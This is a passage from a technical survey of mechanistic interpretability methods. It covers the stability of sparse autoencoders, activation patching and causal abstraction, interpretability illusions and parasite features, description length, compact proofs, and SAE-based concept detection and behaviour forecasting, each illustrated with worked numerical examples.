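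*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights. In tests on four vision models, small changes to the training data could significantly change an ordinary SAE's dictionary. The restriction made SAEs more stable. Older dictionary learning methods were also more stable than ordinary SAEs, but they reconstructed the activations less well.

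Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear across runs. After brief further training, the new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. But the training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

A more stable dictionary is not necessarily closer to the variables the network uses. Suppose the vector for each coloured shape is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, each with strength 1, and all these directions are perpendicular. An archetypal dictionary that does not first subtract the mean can't contain the pure "red" direction, because every average of these vectors includes some shape. Its closest direction is "red" plus half of "square" and half of "circle", which has a cosine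 of 0.82 with "red". Runs might agree on such a direction because the restriction to averages excludes a better one.

A preference for sparsity can have the same effect if it makes every run learn features for whole objects while later layers read colour and shape. Runs may also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, used the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers.

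Stability is still informative. Song and colleagues found that their stability measure tracked how well an SAE had recovered features planted in artificial data. Stability also distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which automatic interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. If two runs disagree, at most one of them can have produced the complete list of a layer's features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition.

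Even a latent that appears with every seed may respond inconsistently to texts with the same meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the average fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as *k* rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. Rare latents often lie just above the cutoff for the *k* largest activations, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Adding a training objective that kept them above their closest competitors raised the average by 8.8 percentage points. Some of these latents may detect particular words, in which case they should switch off when a paraphrase replaces those words.

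## Intervention experiments: whether causal tests single out one explanation

A latent may reappear with every seed even if the network does not use it in its computation. Researchers test whether a network uses a proposed variable by changing the variable and checking whether the output changes.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. When the network receives a number *x*, their activations are *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first and third neurons are perfectly correlated, so a probe can read *x* equally accurately from either and can't distinguish them. Changing them one at a time does distinguish them, because changing the first has no effect on the output, while changing the third changes the output by the same amount.

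*Activation patching* is a common way to make such changes. It runs the network on a base input, replaces part of a layer's activation vector with the values from a second input, called the source, and then runs the rest of the network as usual. With a base of *x* = 1 and a source of *x* = 5, patching the third neuron gives *h* = (1, 0, 5) and *y* = 5. Patching the first gives *h* = (5, 0, 1) and *y* = 1, the same output as without the patch.

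### One swap, worked by hand

Patching can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches its variables to parts of the network. The match is correct if changing a part of the network always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes this as an account of what it means for a network, or a brain, to implement an algorithm.

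One of their examples is a task with four on-off inputs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs of inputs match or neither pair does. The algorithm has two intermediate variables. *B*₁ records whether the first pair matches, *B*₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree. A simplified version of their network has four ReLU neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

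Later layers compute the absolute value of (*h*₁ + *h*₂) − (*h*₃ + *h*₄) and output "yes" if it is zero. To test the hypothesis that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together hold *B*₁, we take the values of these two neurons from the source run and everything else from the base run.

| Run | Inputs | Neurons | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | differs | matches | no |
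| Source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | matches | differs | no |
| Base with *h*₁ and *h*₂ from source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | matches | matches | yes |

The algorithm predicts "yes" for the last row because both pairs now count as matching, and the network also outputs "yes". It can't have copied that answer from either original run, since both output "no". This kind of test is called an *interchange intervention*.

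One success is weak evidence, however, because placing *B*₁ in *h*₁ alone would also have passed this test. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. It is 256 out of 256 when *B*₁ is placed in *h*₁ and *h*₂ together, but 168 out of 256 when it is placed in *h*₁ alone.

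A variable may also lie along a direction that isn't a neuron axis. Researchers then change coordinates with a reversible function called an *alignment map*, swap one or more of the new coordinates, and convert back. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard method, uses gradient descent to find a rotation for which the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

### Enumerating every explanation

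Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could test a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

They searched for explanations in two ways. The first started from circuits. They tested every sub-network by deleting the rest of the network, and accepted it if it still computed XOR without error. They then assigned a logic gate to each remaining neuron, using a threshold to decide which activations counted as 1, and accepted every assignment that fitted the activations. This gave 85 circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

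The second search started from two algorithms, each a formula for XOR, and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the formulas' intermediate variables. A placement of these variables counted if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100% and no larger set of activations would also work. The search found 159 such placements, including some for each formula.

In repeat experiments with different seeds, sizes and logic gates, the median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. It went from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

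These totals include many near-duplicates. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Some differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that never occurs. If we compare only which network inputs make each neuron count as 1, the 24 interpretations reduce to 6.

Even these six depend partly on treating every neuron as either on or off. Both neurons in the circuit's first layer activate weakly when both inputs are on, moderately when one is on, and strongly when neither is. Such a neuron computes "not both" if the threshold for counting it as on is low, and "neither" if the threshold is high. The number of inputs that are off would describe it better than either gate. The second search gives fewer explanations and tests them with interchange interventions, so I would give its counts more weight.

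Méloux and colleagues also looked for conditions that reduce the number of explanations:

- Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts in both searches, but the improvement stopped at about four gates.
- Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29. But each circuit then had more interpretations, so the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of placements hardly changed.
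- Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of formulas that passed, but not the number of placements per formula.
- Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

Only the last of these is a stricter criterion for explanations, since the others change the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stronger form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They did not test how many explanations would meet this criterion.

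Larger networks may not remove the problem. In a wider network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers, which were small enough to enumerate, found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a full-sized language model, but researchers can check whether a search keeps finding the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran this check on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit searches usually score each connection by how much patching it changes the output, average the scores over many inputs, and keep the connections with the highest averages.

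In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs was often about half the mean. Exact scores take too long to compute for large models, so researchers usually estimate them from gradients. The standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their mean.

They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both circuits by the number found in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.56 across all models and tasks. It was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones of the same kind.

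The search settings mattered even more in some cases. In one task, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of the same method found circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared only 3. The circuits were still almost equally accurate, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs, so accuracy gives hardly any reason to choose between them.

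Méloux, Portet and Peyrard distinguish this instability from a true lack of identifiability, because larger samples or better estimates might still make the searches agree. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resamples is above 0.8.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

A patch can also have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. In the three-neuron network from the start of this section, the second neuron is always zero, but the output would change if it were not. Suppose we patch along the diagonal between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base and source vectors are again (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their coordinates along the diagonal are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The patched vector is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

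This equals the output for the source input, so the diagonal seems to carry *x*. But patching the first neuron alone has no effect because later layers ignore it, and patching the second alone has no effect because it replaces zero with zero. Patching along the diagonal takes information from a neuron the network doesn't use and sends it through one that is normally inactive.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a patch can give the right output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, and so misrepresent the mechanism. They called this effect an interpretability illusion. Methods such as DAS can run into this problem because they search for any direction that gives the right output.

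Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS in a reply. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that an explanation found with DAS still lets people predict and manipulate the network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues also argued that a patch isn't necessarily wrong just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeats this second point.

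The three-neuron network supports this second argument. The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 runs along the difference between the base and source vectors, and half of its squared length lies along the ignored first neuron. Yet patching along it turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), a vector that the network produces without patching when *x* = 5. A rule against all directions that include ignored neurons would therefore exclude some sensible ones.

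The diagonal patch instead produces (3, 2, 1), a vector that no input can produce. Both patches work, so someone who only wants to control the output may not care. But the diagonal is a wrong explanation of how the network normally computes its answer. Comparing patched vectors with the vectors that real inputs produce is a useful check.

### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

DAS uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows curved changes of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem assumes that:

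- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text
- different inputs always give different activation vectors, in every layer
- in every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that produces it
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input has its own activation vector, so the map can set the new coordinates for that vector to the values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. A swap then creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map converts back into an activation vector for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect score gives no information about the network.

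Sutter, Minder and colleagues then tested whether maps like this can be learned in practice. They trained a three-layer network on the matching task described above, except that each of the four inputs was a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the accuracy for *B*₁ and *B*₂ fell sharply in the third layer. Earlier work had found the same pattern, which suggested that the variables are easy to find only in early layers. With nonlinear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

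They also used Pythia language models on a task about names. In a sentence such as "Ann and Bo met, and Bo gave a book to", the right continuation is "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, including the two that could not do the task, and the match was perfect for models with random weights.

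An algorithm for the matching task that copies the first input stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, apparently because the nonlinear maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it.

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start of training. The linear result therefore seems much more informative, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't formally justify the preference for linear maps. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and it will miss any variables the model stores in a nonlinear form.

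Another remedy is to require that the map work on new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed, as one would expect of a lookup table. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the choice of test data matters. Geiger and colleagues likewise suggest admitting maps based on how well they support generalisation and prediction. I find this more convincing than requiring linearity alone, because it doesn't assume how a network stores its variables.

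### Reading one direction and changing another

Even with linear maps, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose two features have directions *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. If the first has strength 2 and the second strength 1, the activation vector is 2*a* + *b* = (2.6, 0.8).

The dot product with *a* gives 2.6 instead of 2, because *b* overlaps with *a*. To read the first feature without interference, we need a vector *r* that is perpendicular to *b* and has a dot product of 1 with *a*. That vector is *r* = (1, −0.75), which gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.

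But *r* is a poor direction for changing the feature. Since *r* = 1.56*a* − 0.94*b*, adding *r* to the activation vector increases the first feature by 1.56 and reduces the second by 0.94. Adding *a* increases the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The two directions are about 37 degrees apart, and they coincide only if *a* and *b* are perpendicular. Wattenberg and Viégas call this difference the predict/control discrepancy. Because of it, a probe's direction can fail as a steering direction even when the network uses the feature, so that failure is not good evidence against the feature.

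The same freedom allows a linear map to invent a variable. If *h* is the base vector and *h*′ the source vector, patching one coordinate of a linear map gives

*h* + (*r*·*h*′ − *r*·*h*)*d*,

where *r* reads the coordinate and *d* changes it. The two must satisfy *r*·*d* = 1. A rotation forces them to be the same direction of length 1, but other linear maps don't.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which this goes wrong. A language model correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Let this neuron be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and a second coordinate be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. A sentence about one man then has the vector (−1, −1), and a sentence about one woman has (1, −1).

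If *r* = (1, 1) and *d* = (0, 1), the reading is −2 for the man and 0 for the woman, so the patch adds 2 to the second coordinate. This gives (−1, 1), and the model follows "the man" with "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender. Comparing patched vectors with real ones would not reveal the mistake either, because (−1, 1) is the ordinary vector for a sentence about several men.

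Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with a direction that affects the output, though the model does not connect the two. They also found parasite features in trained models by applying DAS to verb agreement and two-digit addition, with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a variable must pass interchange interventions to describe the computation faithfully, but that passing is not enough, even with linear maps or rotations.

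### Several descriptions of one change

Better tests could in principle catch all of these false positives. But some descriptions of a layer are so closely related that they predict the same result for every swap.

Suppose once more that the vector for a coloured shape is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A researcher who describes the layer by attributes can turn a red square blue by removing "red" and adding "blue". A researcher who describes it by whole objects removes "red square" and adds "blue square". Since

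(blue + square) − (red + square) = blue − red,

both have made the same change to the activation vector, and the network must respond in the same way. Swaps among the four known objects therefore can't decide between the two descriptions. They differ only on new cases, such as the red triangle from the discussion of toy networks.

The same thing happens when a variable takes up several dimensions. Swapping a whole subspace adds *UU*ᵀ(*h*′ − *h*) to the base vector, where *UU*ᵀ is the projection onto the subspace. This projection does not depend on the choice of axes, as with the free axes in learned dictionaries, so the swap can show that the subspace matters but can't favour one set of axes inside it over another.

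Changing one variable also means deciding what to hold fixed. In the tetrahedron from the counting arguments, the coordinates stand for colour, shape and their product, and the red square is (1, 1, 1). If we change its colour and keep its shape, we get the blue square, (−1, 1, −1). If we change its colour and keep the product, we get the blue circle, (−1, −1, 1). The first edit changes only the colour if the basic attributes are colour and shape, and the second does if they are colour and the product.

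Geiger and colleagues give an equivalent example with the matching task. One can describe the task by *B*₁ and *B*₂, or by *B*₁ and the final answer, since *B*₁ and the answer determine *B*₂. In the second description, *B*₁ has no effect on the answer, because changing *B*₁ while holding the answer fixed also changes *B*₂. Each description is correct for its own set of interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not determine where the network represents each variable.

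Interventions can still narrow the choice. We could change only the colour axis of the red square, which gives (−1, 1, 1), and compare the output with that for the blue square, (−1, 1, −1). The two vectors differ only in the product. If the output is the same in this and all similar comparisons, the behaviour under test does not depend on the product, and we can drop it from the list of variables the network uses. No real object has the vector (−1, 1, 1), so the network might treat it unusually, but a consistent lack of effect would be fairly strong evidence that the product is not used.

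Without the product, two of the four descriptions of each tetrahedron remain. For ten tetrahedra, interventions on the activations would eliminate 99.9% of the descriptions, but the number remaining still doubles with each added tetrahedron. Reducing it further requires something else, such as an assumption about sparsity, the weights that take the layer as input, or a comparison of how well each description predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs.

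## Tests of usefulness: description length, prediction and downstream tasks

When several descriptions of a layer fit the results of interventions, a researcher can still choose the one that works best for a particular task, without claiming that it is the true one. The task might be to describe the activations concisely, prove something about the network, detect a concept or predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

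### Counting bits

The *minimum description length* principle is to choose, among descriptions that are accurate enough, the one that takes the fewest bits to send. Imagine sending a layer's activation vectors to someone who has to rebuild them. You send the dictionary once, and then, for every input, you send which elements are active and how strongly. The cost is

total bits = bits for the dictionary + number of inputs × bits per input.

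Suppose each input contains one object with one of 32 colours and one of 32 shapes. All 1,024 combinations are equally common, and every strength is 1, so only the identities of the active elements have to be sent. The layer has 768 dimensions, and each coordinate of a dictionary direction takes 8 bits.

| Dictionary | Elements | Active per input | Bits per input | Bits for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
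| Composed | 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 6,291,456 |
| Factored, blocks known | 64 | 2 | 10 | 393,216 |
| Factored, blocks unknown | 64 | 2 | 10.98 | 393,216 |

If the recipient knows which 32 elements are colours and which 32 are shapes, each attribute takes 5 bits, for a total of 10. Otherwise the sender has to specify one of C(64, 2) = 2,016 pairs, which takes log₂ 2,016 ≈ 10.98 bits.

The composed dictionary is sparser, but which dictionary has the shorter description depends on the codes we allow. If the receiver knows which directions are colours and which are shapes, the factored dictionary has the shorter description, because it takes the same number of bits per input and a sixteenth of the storage. If the receiver doesn't know, the factored dictionary saves about 5.9 million bits of storage but needs an extra 0.98 bits for every input. The composed dictionary then has the shorter description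 after about 6 million inputs, and SAEs often train on billions. However, the sender could label each of the 64 directions as a colour or a shape, using 64 extra bits, which would make the factored dictionary's description shorter for any number of inputs.

Description length also depends on the data. If each colour occurs with only one shape, the composed dictionary needs 32 elements and 5 bits per input. The factored one still needs 64 elements, and 10 bits per input if we code colour and shape separately.

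### Description lengths of real dictionaries

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied this principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. A short code can be unreadable, as a compressed file is, so they also require that a person can understand each latent separately, and that the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations.

For *D* latents and *B* bits per activation strength, they estimate the bits per input as

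L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*).

An existing SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, about 65 of which are active on each token. Each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits to give its strength, so each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits but lose less information, since the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

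The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate element for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as in the formula, gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. The better reason to reject the extreme dictionary is that nobody could store it, and the formula doesn't count storage.

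They also trained SAEs of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide, sparse ones learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length can also limit feature splitting where sparsity would favour it. Suppose two independent attributes are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary with one latent per attribute takes 0.938 bits per input on average. A split dictionary has one latent for "only the first", one for "only the second" and one for "both". It has fewer active latents (0.19 per input instead of 0.20) but takes 0.954 bits. If the attributes instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the split dictionary is again sparser but now takes 0.685 bits,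 compared with 0.938 for one latent per attribute, so a latent for the combination is worth having.

Description length can also favor keeping a general latent when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Using one latent for birds and another for all other animals, coded separately, takes 0.938 bits per input. Sending "animal" first and then, only if it is active, whether the animal is a bird takes 0.922 bits. The second code keeps the "animal" latent active on birds, whereas a preference for few active latents leads to absorption, where that latent is inactive on birds.

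Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among SAEs they had already trained, which takes a lot of compute because it requires many training runs. Their accuracy requirement can also be a limit on how much the reconstruction worsens the network's predictions, which takes the later layers into account.

### Proofs about a network

A good explanation of a network should make it easier to establish how the network behaves without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a score. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head copies whatever it attends to, and it attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4.

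A proof here is a computation on the weights that returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations it takes. If the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the proof has to assume that this part lowers accuracy as much as possible. The table gives averages over the 151 transformers.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
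| Treat the network's paths separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for tightening the bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row doesn't need to check all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, because the attention head takes a weighted average of what it reads. If the network is right on every suitable sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it must also be right on sequences that mix several other values. This leaves on the order of 64^3 cases to check. The proofs in the last two rows avoid checking even these cases by using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

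This fact is only approximately true, and proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for the transformers in which it was closer to true. An explanation therefore scores better if it matches the network more closely or shortens the proof.

The explanation also reaches its score without requiring a choice of basis for the residual stream. Its main matrices show how strongly the model attends from one number to another, or which output a number promotes. Gross and colleagues compute these matrices by multiplying together the matrices that write to the stream and those that read from it, so any change of basis cancels out.

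Worst-case errors accumulate. If 100 parts of a network can each shift a score by 1 in either direction, the worst case is a shift of 100, although shifts with independent random signs would typically add up to about 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the actual errors don't accumulate in this way, and suggest estimating the typical case instead of proving a bound on the worst case.

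*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this method can score any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). But the short proofs guarantee only about 70% accuracy for a one-layer network that is right 99.9% of the time, which suggests that a language model would be much harder.

### Detecting known concepts

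A more practical use for a decomposition is detecting concepts, such as a mention of a basketball player in a text. Changing the basis only rewrites a linear probe's weights, but it can still help if the fitting procedure favours some probes over others, for example by penalising large weights. This should matter most when examples are few or labels are unreliable.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs under such conditions on 113 datasets, using Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they used sparse probing to build classifiers from up to 128 SAE latents. Their baselines were logistic regression and four other methods applied directly to the activation vectors. They then simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, with and without the SAE classifiers as options.

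With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance when examples were few or one class was rare. When some labels were deliberately flipped, an SAE classifier did no better on average than logistic regression. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE classifiers often did worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French text.

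Some earlier studies found an advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can produce one. When every method used only the last token, their SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, SAE classifiers that used each latent's maximum over the whole text beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. The win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that the choice of baseline doesn't explain every disagreement in the literature, since studies also differ in the latents they select and the classifiers they use.

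In one case, a latent did have an advantage over logistic regression. The latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and its output often differed from the labels in a grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority judgement differed from about 25% of the labels. Against the corrected labels, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This is probably because a classifier based on one latent has much less room to learn labelling errors than one with thousands of weights. Logistic regression could also reveal that the labels were unreliable, so the SAE was not needed to discover the problem.

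### Finding unknown concepts

In all of these tests, the researcher names the concept beforehand. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. They acknowledge the poor results on known concepts and cite further ones from Wu and colleagues (2025), who tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected those concepts better than an SAE did, and both prompting and fine-tuning were better at making a model write about them.

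SAEs can also help researchers find what makes people click on a headline. A researcher trains an SAE on vectors that represent headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. The descriptions serve as hypotheses, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks". In a study led by Movva, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than direct prompting, topic models and other alternatives, and people rated them as more helpful.

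An inaccurate latent matters less here than in detection. Once the researcher has got the idea of "surprise" from the latent, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. Different dictionaries might lead to different hypotheses, and more than one could be correct, so a dictionary's success at this task is not evidence that it is unique.

Similar methods have found unexpected patterns in the data used to train language models on human preferences, including a tendency for people to prefer toxic responses. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related kind of sparse dictionary to study how a language model writes rhymes. After a first line that ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it ended with that word. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. It would have been hard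 to guess beforehand which latent to look for.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits these results well, but it has exceptions. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite more recent work in which SAEs do well on known concepts, including a steering study that selects latents more carefully. They also drew the distinction after seeing the results, so new comparisons would test it better.

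### Forecasts on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour on inputs unlike those used to build it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, all strings labelled "true" were properly nested, and all those labelled "false" had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore label all of these strings correctly by counting parentheses or by checking their nesting. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which were not in the training data.

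Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to search for attention heads that distinguish positions where too many parentheses have closed from positions where they haven't. Networks with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer networks, and forecasts that used the attention patterns were more accurate than forecasts from the training settings alone. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Establishing this link required testing many networks on new inputs, but attention patterns and related measurements could then predict which rule a network would apply, even for networks held out from that analysis.

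They then tested whether these heads cause the networks to follow the nesting rule by making all the heads attend equally to every earlier position. Networks with one type of head then followed the rule less often, as expected. Networks with the other, much more common type followed it more often, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. On familiar strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so an experiment limited to those strings would have shown little of these effects.

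Some one-layer networks classified the new strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have caused many errors. Even an accurate account of how these networks handle familiar data could therefore lead to wrong predictions about new data.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. Their best method builds on interchange interventions. In the earlier task about who receives a book, for example, the method copies the variable for the order of the names from a new input into several inputs that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method forecasts that the model's answer to the new input is correct.

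The researchers tested the method on five tasks, each altered in two ways, for example by adding typing errors or changing the language. The method did best in eight of the ten cases. When the names in the book task came from another language, its AUROC was 0.997, while the best forecast based on the model's confidence scored 0.767. It scored slightly lower than the confidence forecast (0.785 against 0.810) on ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism. The method has to run the model on the new input, so it detects likely errors rather than forecasting what the model will say.

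Huang and colleagues also fitted probes on different features to recognise correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of two of these probes on a test of factual recall.

| Features used by the probe | Familiar questions | Another language | Different examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.895 | 0.808 | 0.858 |
| Variables located by interventions | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.917 |

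Neither set of features has an advantage on familiar questions, but the variables located by interventions are clearly better on unfamiliar ones. Forecasting can also distinguish between candidates that have all passed the intervention tests. Some variables in early layers had very high interchange intervention accuracy but were poor at forecasting errors, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between otherwise equally good candidates by how well they forecast.

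Their results differ from those of Li and colleagues, whose most common predictive heads worked against the behaviour they predicted, probably because the two studies make different kinds of forecast. Huang and colleagues forecast which of a single model's answers are correct, so it makes sense that the variables behind those answers help most. Li and colleagues forecast which of many networks learned a given rule, and a by-product of learning the rule can reveal that even if it doesn't help the network apply it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for interpretability.

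### When the ranking depends on the job

How dictionaries rank can depend on how they are used, even for a single quality such as readability. Most interpretability scores count every latent equally, but a few latents often account for much of the activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured hundreds of SAEs. In some of them, the ten most frequently active latents contributed over 30% of the activation on a typical input. The latents that contributed most also tended to be harder to interpret.

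Suppose 990 of an SAE's 1,000 latents score 0.9 on interpretability, and the other ten, which supply 30% of the activation, score 0.3. The plain average is 0.894, but the average weighted by activation is 0.72. A second SAE whose latents all score 0.8 would have a lower plain average but a higher weighted one. Someone browsing for interesting concepts might reasonably prefer the first SAE, but the second is probably better for explaining individual outputs.

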